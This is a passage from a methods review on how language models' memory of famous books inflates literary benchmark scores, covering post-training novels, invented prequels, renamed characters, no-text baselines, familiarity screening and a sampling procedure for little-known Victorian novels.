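Choosing test books at random from the collection keeps the average score fair, but the average doesn't show how the model reached its answers, and good results on a few books it recognises can hide poor results on the rest. Researchers have therefore tried to keep memory out of tests or to measure how much it adds to a score. With every method so far, a model can still use some of what it knows about a book.

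### Books published after training ended

A model can't have memorised a novel that didn't exist when it trained. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *One Thousand and One Pairs* to build NoCha, a test with 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. They recruited 23 people who had recently read such books to write the pairs, each with a true claim and a false one about the same event. In one false claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, Grace calls Levi to help her dispose of a body, but in the novel she calls his brother.

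The model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%. A model that called every claim true would get half the claims right but none of the pairs.

GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of the pairs right, and no open model did better than guessing. People who had read the same books agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 claims. The models tested are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method remains more useful. The whole set cost only $3,330 to build.

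A test like this becomes less reliable over time. Karpinska and colleagues kept most of the claims private so that developers could not train on them, but developers can still train on the books and their reviews. Even in 2024 the books were not fully separate from training data, because 33 of them came out in 2023 and GPT-4o's training data ran to October of that year. Training data collected up to 2026 could cover all 63 books. The researchers planned to keep adding new books, but scores on different sets of books are hard to compare.

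Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *PRELUDE* that newer models have largely solved the public part of NoCha, and link this to growing training corpora. But the public part consists of out-of-copyright classics, which models probably knew all along. GPT-4o correctly labelled 80.2% of a sample of claims about these books without seeing the text, where guessing would give 50%. Success on the classics is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the newer books have lost their value as test material.

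New books are also an unrepresentative sample of literature. NoCha's readers chose books they had read for pleasure, such as Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, so the test is weak evidence of how models handle novels with few readers. Some new novels are sequels whose characters a model may already know. Results on a thriller published this year would be even less useful to a scholar of Victorian fiction, because the language and setting are so different.

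### New questions about known books

Researchers can also write new questions about an old book. Yu and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, invent events in the lives of 40 supporting characters from 13 books before each story begins. Four people who knew the books well labelled each of the 795 invented prequels as consistent with the book or in conflict with it. In one prequel to *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a hermit teaches the general Xiahou Yuan magic that speeds up his marches. The annotators marked it as a conflict because no general in the novel uses magic.

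These prequels are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Searching the web doesn't help much either. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, got 63% right on a sample of 100 prequels, compared with 82% for people who had read the books. Yu and colleagues also found that 88% of the prequels need evidence from more than one part of the book, so a model can't usually answer by finding a single sentence.

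The design does not stop a model from using what it remembers about the book itself. Without any text, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 68.7% of the sample correctly and DeepSeek-R1 65%, while guessing would give about 50%. Giving the models about 20,000 tokens of relevant passages did not raise the best score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 63.3%. The passages may have missed important evidence, since the novels are far longer than 20,000 tokens. But if a model does no better with passages than without them, its score is poor evidence of reading comprehension.

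Some of the correct answers were also lucky. When Yu and colleagues checked the models' explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both the right answer and a sound reason for only 43% of the prequels, compared with 79% for people.

A scholar could also write prequels for a forgotten novel, but would need to know it thoroughly. Yu's annotators had read the books several times and still took about ten minutes to label each prequel, and some of their disagreements arose because they interpreted a character differently.

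### Changing names in a known text

Altering a famous text is easier than finding an unknown one. Researchers usually replace the characters' names throughout and compare a model's scores on the two versions, as in the studies by Jiang and Ferraro and by Kang and colleagues.

The choice of new names affects how often models recognise a work. Jiang and Ferraro gave three models 200 passages of about 300 words from 40 television series, films and novels, and asked which work each came from. They tried replacing names with placeholders such as "P0", names from the same culture ("Andrew" for "Sheldon") and names from a different one ("Jie Zhang"). Names from a different culture reduced recognition most in all three models. They also collected 300 human judgements, and in none of them did a person find that the new names had changed the correct answer or made it unclear. Kang and colleagues averaged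 their results over two sets of new names, which makes it less likely that one odd choice caused a drop.

Models can sometimes recognise a text even after its names have been changed. ∞Bench, an earlier collection of tests on long documents, replaced the main names in its novels. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, the model recognised the originals and identified which names had changed.

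New names can also mislead a model. *WHODUNIT* (2025), which tests whether models can find the culprit in mystery stories, includes versions whose characters are renamed after Harry Potter characters or Hollywood celebrities. If a model does worse on these, it may have been relying on its memory of the original mystery, or the new names may have biased its answer, for example towards a suspect called Voldemort.

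Literary scholars have less freedom to alter a text than these experiments suggest. They can change the names when testing whether a model can estimate how much story time passes, but they can't rewrite the prose when testing whether it can date a text, because the vocabulary and syntax are the evidence for the date. With the names changed, a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* still contains Austen's sentences, which a model may have memorised.

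Telling a model not to use its memory is a much weaker remedy than changing names. Jiang and Ferraro instructed models to identify speakers from relationships, events and personality, and not to retrieve remembered lines. Accuracy fell by about 10%, whereas new names cut GPT-4o's accuracy by more than half. Part of the 10% drop may be due to a less helpful prompt rather than less use of memory.

### Asking the questions without the text

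A researcher can estimate how much memory contributes to a model's score by asking the same questions without supplying the book. *NovelQA* (2024), a test on well-known novels, did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Without the book, GPT-4 correctly answered 60.94% of the multiple-choice questions and 34.30% of the open ones, and Claude 2.1 answered 51.77% and 22.36%. Guessing explains some of the difference between the two formats, since a model can rule out unlikely options without knowing the novel.

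Yu and colleagues ran the same check with GPT-4o on about 100 questions from each of five tests. They also gave the model up to 10,000 tokens of passages that software had retrieved from the book.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-4o without the book | GPT-4o with retrieved passages | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
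| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 23.9 | 64.3 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |

The human score for ∞Bench is an assumption, because its developers reported only that people do almost perfectly. The tests have different guessing rates, so the raw scores are hard to compare. A fairer figure is the share of the distance between guessing and human performance that memory alone covers:

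memory share = (score without the book − guessing) ÷ (human score − guessing)

For ∞Bench this share is (77 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 69%, even though its developers had swapped the names. For PRELUDE it is 19%. The share also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% on PRELUDE, a share of 58%, so one model may be able to answer from memory a test that another mostly cannot.

On the public part of NoCha and on NarrativeQA, GPT-4o scored higher without any of the book's text than with passages from it. A researcher who saw only the 68.3% score with passages might have taken it as evidence of reading comprehension.

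Subtracting a model's score without the novel from its score with the novel can underestimate its reading ability. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the novel and 70 with it. It may have found all 70 answers in the novel, including the 60 it already knew, so the difference of ten is a minimum. The 40 questions it missed without the novel are more informative. If it still gets the original 60 right, it now answers 10 of those 40 correctly, or 25%. Memory explains less of this score, but these may be the harder questions, so 25% is not a fair estimate for the whole test.

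The check can also underestimate how much a model has memorised. Models often recall more when they see part of a text, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Beloved*, so a passage may trigger recall that a question alone doesn't. A cautious model may refuse to answer without the book, so the prompt should require a guess.

For summaries, the equivalent is to give the model only a title and author. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) had nine models summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, both from the title and author alone and from the full text. With the basic prompt, summaries averaged 477 tokens from the title and author and 763 from the text. Those from the text also named more people, places and other entities (7.8 per hundred words against 6.7). These figures don't measure accuracy. All 150 novels have plot summaries on Wikipedia, so they are much better documented than a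 typical forgotten novel.

Some developers go further and remove questions that a model can answer without the text. Kang and colleagues had a small model attempt each multiple-choice question from the answer options alone, and rewrote any that it got right. Their automated checks rejected 81.4% of 8,544 candidate questions. This method is good at removing options that give the answer away, but it doesn't detect what a larger model remembers about the story. Qwen3.8-Max still lost almost ten points when the researchers changed the characters' names.

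*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) keeps only the literary works from NarrativeQA, corrects or removes faulty questions and strips extraneous text from the books. This makes the scores more reliable, but a model remembers the books as well as it did before, so better questions alone don't remove the distortion from popularity.

### Measuring how familiar each book is

A researcher can measure each book's familiarity and group the results by it, instead of trying to remove memory from a test. For example, Chang and colleagues ranked books by name cloze accuracy and compared the top and bottom tenths. Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy for each title, which lets readers see whether a few famous books account for a good average.

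Name cloze is less useful for ranking little-known novels, because most of them score near zero. A model that scores zero on a novel may still know other things about it. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of checks to find stories that six recent models did not know, for an experiment on how models play fictional characters.

| What the model receives | What it has to do | What success may reveal |
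|---|---|---|
| The opening 300 words | Identify the work | Recognition of the text |
| A 50-word passage with one name hidden | Supply the name | Memorised wording or knowledge of the characters |
| A 60-word extract | Write the exact next words | Memorised text |
| The title and a synopsis of the opening situation | Predict the ending | Knowledge of the plot |
| The title, author and place of publication | Show whether it knows the story | Knowledge about the work |

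Zhang and colleagues chose from magazine stories published in 2026 and unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They kept a story only if none of the five checks showed that any of the six models was familiar with the text. They reviewed every suspicious result by hand and traced them all to causes such as easily guessed names and scene headings that all scripts share. They replaced one story because any model could guess its hidden names. A purely automatic screen would have rejected some unfamiliar stories, so a little manual checking is worthwhile. The five checks can't prove that a text was absent from the training corpus, but a model that shows no familiarity with it on any of them has little memory to draw on.

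Comparing familiar with unfamiliar books works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Genre alone can make a large difference to scores. The six commercial models that Karpinska and colleagues tested averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction such as fantasy. Nearly all of these books were new, so memorisation can explain little of the gap. The researchers suggest that models can use general knowledge to follow a story set in the real world, but must learn an invented world from the text.

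Science fiction and fantasy are also among the modern books GPT-4 has memorised best. If these genres made up much of the familiar group, their difficulty could hide the benefit of memorisation. A matched comparison would pair each famous novel with an obscure one of the same decade, genre and length, and with digital text of similar quality.

The test would also need many books. Suppose a model answers about 60% of questions correctly, and each group has 57 books with one question per book, as in Chang's comparison of tenths. The 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 740 books in each group. Extra questions about the same book help less, because a model that recognises a book can use that knowledge on all of them.

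### Models with a searchable training corpus

All these checks use a model's behaviour to infer what it trained on. OLMo's developers publish its training corpus, so researchers can look up whether it contains a particular book.

Infini-gram, a search index for very large corpora, makes it practical to count how often a phrase occurs. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the tokens that follow, as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list, and calculates the number of copies from their positions. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, finding each one takes only about 43 halvings.

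Chang's team used search engines to count matches for ten-word strings from novels. A scholar can run the same count on the text that OLMo trained on. Searching that text can also explain surprising results, such as OLMo 2 completing a Wikipedia passage that had seemed too recent to be in its training data.

Exact searches miss near-copies, so searching for several short strings is safer than searching for one long one, and the scholar should try them with and without punctuation. The scholar also has to search for the author's name and the book's title to find reviews and summaries. Developers train models in stages, so the index must cover the data from every stage, including the examples that teach a model to follow instructions.

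A search of OLMo's corpus is only indirect evidence about a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose developer may have trained it on other books. Making a corpus open also does not make it more balanced. Researchers can search it to find which books are over-represented and allow for this, but the model has still learned those books better.

### A procedure for little-known novels

Suppose a scholar wants to know how well a model estimates the passage of story time in a collection of 2,000 little-known Victorian novels.

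1. Draw about 220 novels at random from the collection and one 250-word passage at random from each. If the model's estimates have a correlation of about 0.5 with human ones, a sample of this size gives a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way.

2. Have two people estimate the time in every passage without seeing the title or the model's answers. How well they agree with each other is a guide to how well a model could be expected to do. Keep their estimates off the web until the study is finished.

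3. Record the exact version of the model and turn off its web search. Then screen each novel with the checks in the table above, and review by hand any that the model seems to know. Mark these novels but keep them in the sample, because removing them would make it unlike the collection. If the model's training corpus is searchable, look up strings from each passage as well.

4. Run the task on the original passages, then on copies with the characters' names changed throughout. Have a reader check that the altered passages still make sense. For questions about plot, also run the task without the text and require the model to guess.

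5. Report the result for the whole sample, then separately for the novels that the model recognised and those it didn't, with a margin of error for each. If the model recognised only a handful, their separate score will be too uncertain to interpret. To find out how much fame would have helped, add a matched set of famous novels and report it separately, since including it in the average would recreate the original problem.

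6. Repeat the screening and the task whenever the model changes. A newer model may have trained on novels that the old one had never seen, or on the passages and human estimates from this study if the scholar has since published them.
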